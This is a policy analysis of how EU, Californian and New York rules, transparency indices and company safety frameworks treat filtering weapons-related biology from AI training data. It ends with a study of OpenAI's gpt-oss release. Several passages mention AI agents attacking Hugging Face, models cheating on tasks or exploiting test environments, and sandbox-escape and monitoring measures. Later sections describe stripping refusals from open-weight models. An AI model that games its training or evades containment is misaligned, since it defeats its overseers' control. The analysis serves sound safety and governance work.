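Information in the form can go to the AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. Downstream providers should receive their part without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities see the form only if the AI Office requests it, and each request must give a legal basis and cover only strictly necessary items. The public has no right to see any of it, though the chapter encourages companies to consider publishing some of it.

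A company could describe a safety filter in two of the fields on data. The first, "data curation methodologies", is for a general description of how the company turned the data it acquired into training data. The field's examples are routine, such as filtering out advertisements. All three audiences can see this field.

The second is "measures to detect unsuitability of data sources", where the company describes any methods it used to detect sources that are unsuitable "considering the model's intended uses". The examples are illegal content, CSAM, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that would lead to unlawful processing. Only the AI Office and national authorities can see the answer.

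The list of examples is open-ended, so a company whose terms of use forbid weapons work could reasonably count weapons-related biology as unsuitable. But it could also decide that a virology journal is a suitable source for a general-purpose assistant, and leave its biology filter out of this field.

### The argument over "harmful" content

An earlier version of the form, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, left less room for this. It required companies to describe any methods they used to address "illegal or harmful content in the training data", which would fairly easily include weapons knowledge.

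*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that the AI Act only requires companies to describe how they detect unsuitable data sources, and that asking about harmful content and personal data goes beyond this. It recommends limiting the question to cases where detection is technically feasible and the law is clearer about what is unsuitable, and gives CSAM as its only example.

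The objection has some merit, because dual-use biology has no equivalent of the legal definition and lists of known images that make CSAM easier to detect.

However, this is a better argument against a duty to remove harmful content than against a duty to describe what a company already does. Both versions of the question cover methods "if any", so a company can say that it has no method or describe the flaws in its classifier.

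The final wording is a compromise. The drafters dropped "harmful" and moved closer to the language of the Act, but they did not limit the question to CSAM, and they kept personal data in it. For weapons filters, the change probably made the wording worse, because a company now has to decide that the data was unsuitable before it has anything to report.

### Filling in the form for an invented model

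Suppose a company that has signed the Code collects five billion documents. It uses a classifier to find biology with possible weapons uses and removes 400 million documents (8%), leaving 4.6 billion. For each relevant field, the table gives a candid answer and a sparse one that the field's wording might also allow.

| Field | Candid answer | Sparse answer | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | "We removed duplicates and advertisements. A classifier scored each document for biology with weapons uses, and we removed the top 8%." | "We removed duplicates and filtered for quality and safety." | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
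| Unsuitable sources | "We checked images against lists of known abuse material. We also treated weapons-related biology as unsuitable." | "We checked images against lists of known abuse material." | AI Office, national authorities |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | "We filtered because we expected an unfiltered model to reach our threshold for biological risk." | "We chose the data to balance quality and cost." | AI Office, national authorities |
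| Number of data points | 4.6 billion documents | The same | AI Office; national authorities may get a rounder figure |

The form has no field for the dataset's size before filtering, so a reader of the sparse answers could not work out that 400 million documents had been filtered out. National authorities are entitled to the dataset's size to only one significant figure, so they might see "5 billion", which is also the size of the unfiltered dataset.

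The AI Office and downstream providers can both ask for additional information if they need it, and downstream providers may have more reason to. Signatories must give downstream providers the further information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, although signatories can protect trade secrets. For example, a customer building software for vaccine researchers might find the model oddly weak in virology, ask why, and learn about the filter before any regulator does.

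### The public summary

All providers, including those that release open-source models, must also publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must use the Commission's template whether or not they have signed the Code. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summaries are meant to help copyright holders, people whose personal data a company may have used, and researchers who study the risks associated with the data. But the Commission asks for little detail about filtering because it wanted to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

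The closest question in the template is section 3.2, on removing illegal content. Companies describe in general terms the measures, such as keyword lists and classifiers, that they use to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. The template mentions CSAM, terrorist content and unauthorised use of intellectual property. It excludes "data selection practices", such as selecting data to make a model more capable.

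Most of the 400 million documents in the example are lawful scientific writing and would not count as illegal content, though a bomb-making guide written for terrorists presumably would. The invented company could therefore answer section 3.2 in full by describing its checks for abuse material.

A company might have to hint at its biology filter elsewhere in the template. If it uses only part of a large public dataset, such as an archive of web pages, it must indicate its general approach to choosing that part. "We filtered for quality and safety" would probably be enough. Companies must also state the amount of training data, but the highest band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so removing 8% of a very large dataset would rarely change the answer. Section 3.3 has an optional space for other information about data processing.

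The entry on text in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI does not explain what "safety" covers, mention filtering for weapons knowledge, or give a figure for how much data it removed. On illegal content, it says its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. It answers section 3.3 with "N/A". Readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed any dangerous biology content.

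Many companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, and none for the major providers' recent models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, which also produced the quality assessment, had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese provider.

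The group mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. These grades are a poor guide to safety filtering, since only 17 of the 242 criteria that Blankvoort and colleagues developed are about the data processing section. The AI Accountability Lab's complaint about vague language is more relevant. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves it unclear whether it used them for a particular model. xAI's summary for Grok described no measures against illegal content.

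### California's question about cleaning

California's AB 2013 comes closer to asking developers directly about filtering. Its main provisions, in *Civil Code section 3111*, require developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they make available to Californians. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, with a few exceptions such as defence systems that only the federal government can use.

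The ninth of the summary's twelve points is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. This covers more than illegal content, so the invented company should answer that it modified its data, partly to reduce the model's knowledge of biological weapons. It would not have to describe its classifier, give the 8% figure or explain how well the filter worked.

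Developers' actual answers can be much less informative. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in one short statement. OpenAI writes that it processes its datasets "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models", and it refers readers to its system cards. It does not give safety as a purpose, although its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra repeatedly mentions safety filtering. The Californian statement therefore seems incomplete on safety filtering.

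The law firm Goodwin notes in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets, and it expects other developers to base their disclosures on these early examples. Developers also face little pressure to write more because, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, AB 2013 does not set out a specific enforcement mechanism or penalty.

xAI sued California's attorney general to block enforcement of the state's training data transparency law (AB 2013), arguing that it violates the US Constitution. A district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI also claims that information about its training data is a trade secret, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. In mid-2026, CAIDP expected a ruling on the appeal later that year. If xAI wins, developers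 may no longer have to tell the public why they cleaned their data.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks, including the kind a weapons filter is meant to reduce. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk.

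The developer has to explain in its framework how it applies mitigations based on the results of those assessments. It could do this without discussing its pretraining data. It can also redact trade secrets from what it publishes.

Senate Bill 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised a pretraining filter in its framework would therefore have something close to a legal duty to use one, at least until it amended the framework. This makes the promise more valuable to the public, but gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

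The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and gives developers similar freedom to choose their mitigations.

### Who would learn about the filter

The table combines the EU and Californian rules for the invented model. It assumes that the company answers truthfully but volunteers nothing.

| Fact | The public | The AI Office |
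|---|---|---|
| The company filtered its data for safety | Probably, in general terms | Yes, if it requests the form |
| The filter targeted biology with weapons uses | Only if the company gives this purpose under AB 2013 | Yes, if the company relies on the filter in its Model Report; otherwise it may have to ask |
| The filter removed 8% of documents | No | Only if it asks |
| How often the classifier made mistakes | No | Perhaps, as a limitation in the Model Report or on request |
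| How much harmless biology the model lost | No | Only if the company measured it and the AI Office asks |
| How an unfiltered version would have performed | No | Only if the company trained one |

Even the company may not know the last two facts. The rules mainly cover records of what a developer did, while establishing these facts would take further experiments. An outsider would also need these facts most to judge whether the filter was worthwhile.

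### What the indices reward

Outside researchers also score companies on their disclosures. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, later became vice-chair of the working group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, one of them was "harmful data filtration", and a developer could earn the point by describing the filter it used to remove harmful content. Because the index measures transparency, a developer with a poor filter could earn the point by describing it clearly, while one that filtered carefully but kept the details secret would not.

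For the December 2025 edition, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and asked more generally how and why developers process their data. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although changes to the questions and to the set of companies make the two averages hard to compare. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. These totals cover topics from computing power to usage policies, so they do not show how well a company explained any filtering of weapons knowledge.

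The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index focuses more on what companies do than on how they describe their training data. A panel of experts grades them in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The 2025 editions do not appear to include a separate indicator for pretraining data filtering. Reviewers did consider whether companies protect their safeguards against fine-tuning, so they could have given a developer of open-weight models some credit there for a filter. To earn it, the developer would have needed to publish evidence that the filter withstood fine-tuning. Neither the EU's public summary nor AB 2013 requires such evidence.

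## Company safety frameworks: what each says about training data

OpenAI's main safety framework lists training-data filtering as one of several possible safeguards against misuse. Google's framework mentions training data only as something to check for tampering. Neither company makes filtering a condition for releasing a model, partly because companies usually choose safeguards after testing a trained model, when it is too late to filter its pretraining data.

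### From threshold to safeguard

Safety frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The first, a capability threshold, identifies abilities that could enable extreme harm if the company added no safeguards. If a model crosses it, the company uses a second threshold to decide whether training or deployment is acceptable.

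OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use connected tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

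The process has four main steps:

1. OpenAI tests the model before deployment, using a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It aims to measure everything a determined attacker could get out of the model, which may mean fine-tuning it if OpenAI plans to release the weights.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more research.
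3. If the model has crossed one, OpenAI works out how severe harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each route, and decides how to measure them. A "Safeguards Report" records all this, along with the remaining risk.
4. The group recommends whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development.

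### OpenAI names filtering as an option

In an appendix to its safety framework, OpenAI lists "unlearning or training-data filtering to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge" as a possible safeguard to support the claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model. The other examples under this claim are refusal training, editing the model's internal activity while it runs, and making it resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI says the list is illustrative, and it does not commit to using filtering.

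The entry mainly concerns biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that reaches High in AI research. The entry focuses on knowledge, whereas the EU Code's example of filtering is about undesirable tendencies. OpenAI separately lists safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own initiative, and none involves training data. It notes that measures against misuse could also limit what such a model can do.

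OpenAI's suggested measures of success suit other safeguards better than filtering. They include red-teaming (paying people or using software to attack the safeguards), counting the jailbreaks found in earlier releases, and offering rewards for new ones. These are good tests of whether a user can get past a refusal. For a filter, OpenAI would also need to know how much fine-tuning, or how much information in a prompt, would restore the ability it removed. Red-teamers could find this out only if OpenAI let them modify the model.

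This version of the framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest OpenAI has published. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios, OpenAI is also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. This could in principle include the choice of pretraining data, but the more specific changes Axios describes are stronger monitoring and higher safeguards when OpenAI scales up post-training.

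### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with newer laws. The document serves as the framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must adopt as a signatory of the EU Code. OpenAI says it will keep using the *Preparedness Framework* as well, including where its practices go further than the law.

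In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that take into account how it releases a model. The wording closely follows the Code's but leaves out its list of examples, which includes filtering. The document mentions training data only as one of the assets that OpenAI protects from unauthorised access.

OpenAI therefore names filtering in its voluntary framework but not in the one it wrote for regulators. This difference may have little practical effect, because even the voluntary framework says only that filtering "could" support a claim of safety, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to follow it. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may be more specific, since the Code requires a description of the mitigations for each risk tier.

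OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it could not rule this out. This gives OpenAI a possible reason to filter training data. A filter that reliably kept a model's knowledge of biology low could help show that the model had not crossed the threshold, and OpenAI might then need fewer restrictions on its use. OpenAI would also need good evidence that the missing knowledge was hard to restore.

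### Google's check for tampering

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI systems that accelerate or automate AI research. A model reaches the CBRN level if it could help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 adds a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for attacks that would be significant but not severe.

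Google divides its mitigations into security mitigations, which protect the model's weights from theft or unauthorised changes, and deployment mitigations, which limit misuse and misaligned behaviour. Its examples of deployment mitigations against misuse are safety post-training, monitoring, action against users' accounts, fixing jailbreaks, checking users' identities and paying people to find flaws.

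The only specific measure involving training data is for security. Google suggests "review of model training data for signs of tampering" as one of the measures a company might take against insiders and well-resourced attackers. Like the tampering checks in the EU Code, this review is meant to detect sabotage, not dangerous knowledge.

Google leaves some room for filtering. It says it applies mitigations throughout a model's life, including during training and, where appropriate, before the model reaches a capability level. But it also says it may choose specific mitigations only "when a T/CCL is reached", meaning a tracked or critical capability level. That would be too late to filter the model's pretraining data.

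The framework has a similar gap for open-weight models. Google recognises that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into it. Google accepts that the benefits of release may outweigh the risks, but does not say that filtering the training data could affect that judgment.

### Anthropic, Amazon and other developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns safeguards to "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes the ASL-3 deployment standard as it stood in November 2025. Its listed requirements include threat modelling, several layers of defence, red-teaming, rapid fixes, monitoring and provisions for trusted users. None of these is specifically about training data, though Anthropic could have used a data filter as one layer of defence. The Future of Life Institute calls the requirements high-level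 outcomes without actionable and measurable protocols.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies more on published roadmaps and Risk Reports, but it is unconfirmed whether any of these documents mentions filtering. Risk Reports would be a natural place to credit filtering, since a company can use them to describe what it did to a particular model and how much that reduced the risk.

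Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. In a report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon adds that it measures its models' maximum capabilities. The safety framework reportedly has a heading on training-data safeguards, which would give data a more prominent place than it has in OpenAI's or Google's framework. The heading alone would not show whether Amazon removes weapons knowledge from its training data, because it could also cover safeguards against illegal images or tampering.

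METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Meta, Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA among the twelve developers with published frameworks. The table leaves them out because their positions on filtering are unconfirmed.

| Framework | Reference to training data | Role of filtering | Related risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | "Training-data filtering" in a list of possible safeguards | Option | Misuse, mainly for biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks |
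| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | An asset to protect | Not named | Unauthorised access |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) | A possible check for tampering | Not named | Insiders and well-resourced attackers |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 deployment standard (as of November 2025) | None in the Future of Life Institute's list of requirements | Not named in that list | Misuse |
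| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | Reportedly a heading on training-data safeguards | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Why the design favours later safeguards

The most obvious reason is that a company can still add refusal training, classifiers or identity checks after a model crosses a threshold, but filtering would mean repeating pretraining.

Waiting also lets the company avoid a safeguard it may not need. If it filters the data for a model that would have been below the threshold anyway, the model loses some useful biology knowledge for little benefit. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 team did the opposite and filtered aggressively at the start. That could also work for weapons knowledge if the company can predict roughly which material will matter.

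The companies also want to keep useful capabilities. In the change log of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". This is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask similar questions, and the company can give the researcher more access after verifying their identity, whereas filtering the training data removes the knowledge for both. The company can't control who uses an open-weight model after release, so there is a stronger case for reducing that model's capability.

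The effect of filtering is also hard to measure, because a company usually has no unfiltered version of its model for comparison. In the same change log, OpenAI calls it a "flawed approach" to judge safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, and prefers to assess each safeguard separately. This makes sense for refusals, because a model that refuses may score badly while still having knowledge that a jailbreak could bring out. But a filter is meant to lower the model's capability, so capability tests are among the best evidence of whether it worked, provided the testers also try fine-tuning the model and giving it relevant information.

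A company can do some of its planning before the tests. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. To use filtering as one of those safeguards, it would have to make that prediction before pretraining, based on earlier models, the planned amount of computation and the contents of the dataset.

### Crediting a filter for a low score

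Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if it scores below the threshold, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. A company that filtered successfully could therefore release the model without the extra safeguards, which is a potentially large incentive to filter. But neither Google nor OpenAI expressly requires a company to record that filtering kept the model below the threshold.

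The reason for a low score can matter after release. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. It expects an unfiltered model to score about 70%, so it filters the training data, and the model scores 52%. The company releases the model as below the threshold. Six months later, the company lets the model search scientific papers, and the score rises to 64%, above the threshold.

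If the company had recorded that its safety judgment depended on the model lacking certain knowledge, it would have known to repeat the test before adding search. OpenAI requires a new assessment if a change in how it deploys a model, such as a significant new feature, means that its existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Staff are more likely to notice such a change if the original report explains what kept the score low.

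To justify counting its filter as a safety measure, a company could make an "inability argument", that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. The company would describe what the filter removed, show that the model still performed poorly on tests of that capability after fine-tuning and with access to relevant documents, and list the changes that would require new tests. Comparing smaller models trained with and without the filter could help show its effect, but not exactly how the full-size model would have behaved without it.

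OpenAI may have to make some of this public, because for major deployments it promises to publish any context about a model's development that was "decisive" in the decision to deploy it. If a filter kept a model below the High threshold and OpenAI released the model for that reason, the promise would seem to cover the filter. But OpenAI would first have to recognise that the filter was decisive, and it can redact such disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property.

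OpenAI says that when it fine-tunes or distils a model it has found to be below the High threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe it has become significantly more capable. Fine-tuning on technical biology should count as such a reason for a model trained on filtered data.

### Crediting a filter above the threshold

If a filtered model still crosses the threshold, the company could list the filter in its Safeguards Report as one of several protections, with evidence of how much effort an attacker would need to restore what the filter removed. This would be most useful before an open-weight release.

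The company should not count the same benefit twice. Suppose the filter lowers a model's score from 80% to 65%, and the threshold is 60%. The 65% already includes the filter's benefit, so the company cannot subtract another 15 points when it estimates the remaining risk. It could still argue that the filter makes the remaining gap hard to close, which the score does not measure.

A threshold on one model could also trigger filtering for the next. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn that a model may soon reach one. When a model sets off an alert, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response plan. For CBRN weapons, the plan could require Google to audit and filter the data for the next pretraining run, or explain why not. This would use the existing tests and give the people who prepare the data a clear instruction early enough to act on it. METR's example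 framework already treats filtering similarly, as a way to delay reaching a dangerous capability.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI proposed an earlier form of review in September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a structured argument that uses evidence to show how risky something is, which other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI describes this level of rigour as an aspiration, because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

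The proposal is about stopping models from misbehaving during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its main measures:

- **Alignment.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- **Training datasets.** AI agents should help clean the datasets, with manual review and quality checks as well.
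- **Containment.** Developers should invest heavily in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model, and have other models try to break out of them.
- **Monitoring.** Live monitors should detect harmful actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should keep records that nobody can alter.

Cleaning the datasets changes the training data, but The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so pretraining data is outside their scope. The aim also differs from that of pretraining filtering. Reinforcement learning datasets consist largely of tasks for the model to attempt, so cleaning them presumably means finding and removing tasks that reward cheating. This might make a model more honest, but it would not remove the model's knowledge of biology.

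Requiring a safety case before training continues is still a significant change from testing a model shortly before release. If OpenAI extended this requirement to pretraining, staff would have to explain before a run why the data was acceptable. They could cite a filter, an audit that found little dangerous material, or later safeguards that made filtering unnecessary. Any of these explanations would leave a record of the decision, and no framework described here clearly requires such a record.

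OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) suggests that the company has moved in a different direction. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. Its four layers of protection are alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. They do not include choosing what a model learns in pretraining. OpenAI also says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because the model's alignment is less certain then. This is sensible for an agent that might attack other computers, but a sandbox offers no protection against someone who later asks the released model for help with a weapon.

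### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much the frameworks commit companies to do. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

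Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments that others have already made. In "risk treatment", which covers mitigations, the median was 21%, and combining the best existing commitments would again give 54%. These scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google's.

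Stelling and colleagues recognise three categories of mitigation, none specifically for data preparation. Containment measures protect a model from theft or escape. Deployment measures, such as fine-tuning, input and output filters, and monitoring, prevent misuse. Assurance processes provide positive evidence of safety if the other measures are insufficient. A commitment to filter pretraining data could presumably count as a deployment measure, and an argument that filtering left the model unable to cause harm could count towards assurance. But under these categories a company has no particular reason to choose filtering and could presumably do well without it.

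Their general standard is more favourable to filtering than these categories suggest, because they want companies to specify mitigations in advance. They criticise promises to "develop" mitigations later and phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". This matters most for filtering, because a company that waits until after testing to decide has already trained the model without it.

Another limit of the study is that it grades frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what companies do. It assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company that promises a filter and builds a poor one could score well. A company that filters every model but never promises to would get no credit for filtering.

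## Open-weight releases: gpt-oss and the case for filtering before release

OpenAI removed material about CBRN weapons from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. However, its published case for releasing them rests mainly on tests of a version of the larger model that it had deliberately trained to be dangerous. OpenAI has not shown that the filter affected the results. In the one comparison it reported, halving some of the biology data made no substantial difference.

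### What a developer gives up

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't monitor use, close accounts, repair a safeguard that fails or recall the copies.

Open-weight models can be released with refusal training, but it is easy to remove. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. Steph Guerra, who worked on the study, said in a RAND interview that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Attackers may not need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result for others to download.

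Removing a model's refusals does not restore knowledge that filtering kept out of the model. This is why filtering outlasted post-training safeguards in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, and why it could help a developer meet the EU Code's requirement for robust mitigations.

Guerra warns against relying on any one safeguard. Getting information from a model is a small step towards an attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials and then make, test and release a biological agent. She therefore also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early and preparing to respond quickly.

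### OpenAI's two changes to the data

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the filtering only briefly. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model it ran on its own servers. OpenAI lists the filtering alongside refusal training as part of its approach to safety training.

Reusing GPT-4o's filter for gpt-oss saved OpenAI the work of building another one, but that filter was built for a model OpenAI could monitor and restrict after release. A developer might reasonably want to filter more heavily when it can do neither. OpenAI does not say whether it adjusted the filter for gpt-oss, how much text the filter removed or how often it made mistakes.

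A second change appears only in an accompanying paper by OpenAI researchers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also "downsampled" several biology-related datasets, so the model saw about half as much of them. Downsampling is much less selective than the filter, which is meant to remove nearly all documents of a dangerous kind. It leaves many of those documents in, so a fact that appears in dozens of papers would probably remain in the training data.

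### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the wrong hands. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do to gpt-oss-120b, the larger model:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero.
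2. They trained one version further in biology, using expert data and a web browser.
3. They trained another version on cybersecurity challenges.
4. They compared these versions with human experts, with other open-weight models and with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold.

The table shows how the biology version did against some of the human baselines OpenAI reports.

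| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after this training.

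The fine-tuned model was strong on questions about biological knowledge and weak at working out why an experiment had failed. This does not look like the effect of filtering, which should mainly reduce what a model knows. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to the web browser and to the training against refusals. One possible explanation is that the browser supplied facts the filter had removed. If so, the filter may have worked as intended and still offered little protection against an attacker with a search tool.

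### Whether the filter made a difference

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, to estimate the effect of training on less biology data. The two models did about equally well on general tests, but OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology. However, after they trained o4-mini to stop refusing, it did about as well as gpt-oss in biology.

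They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins" and suggest that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. If that is because removing such text had little effect in the first place, then removing it was not much of a safeguard.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the CBRN filter. It tests the downsampling, and if o4-mini's data went through the same CBRN filter, the comparison cannot show what that filter did. The two models may also differ in many other ways. OpenAI could have learned more by training two small models that differed only in the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

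Training gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed would have tested durability more directly. Wallace and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that it might have improved the model more than reinforcement learning did. Their imagined attacker could afford to try, but would still need to find suitable documents. At $4 per chip-hour, the rate that Maiwald and colleagues use, $1 million would buy 250,000 hours, or about 12% of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI spent training gpt-oss-120b.

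The "worst case" in the paper's title is therefore the worst result that OpenAI's researchers could get by building on what the model already knew. The test is good evidence about that kind of attack and was unusually thorough for an open-weight release in 2025, but it does not show how quickly an attacker could reverse the filter.

### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the fine-tuned model was below the High threshold and did not add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues say these results "contributed to" the decision, and that OpenAI also considered threat models and available safeguards. The filter could have counted among the safeguards, but OpenAI does not say that it did, so by the standard used for the other documents, OpenAI reported filtering without clearly crediting it.

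The second part of the case, often called "marginal risk", could discourage filtering. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. During testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found that they had caught up with gpt-oss on tests relevant to biosecurity. An attacker could use one of those models instead, so a better filter on gpt-oss might have protected very few people.

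This argument is fair for a single release but works less well as a policy for a whole industry, because each developer can point to the previous release and capabilities can keep rising in small steps. Wallace and colleagues make the same point, and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High threshold. A developer could then no longer justify a release by saying the model was below the threshold, and would need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Filtering is most valuable for the first open-weight model that capable, since attackers would have no equivalent to switch to.

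### What outsiders could check

Before the release, OpenAI showed METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the fine-tuning data, and let them question its authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a test that the model could not have seen online and training data on debugging lab protocols.

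SecureBio also ran its own tests, which were a useful outside check of the model's capability. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1 but was less reliable than o3. OpenAI describes no recommendations about the pretraining filter and does not say that the reviewers examined the filter or the data.

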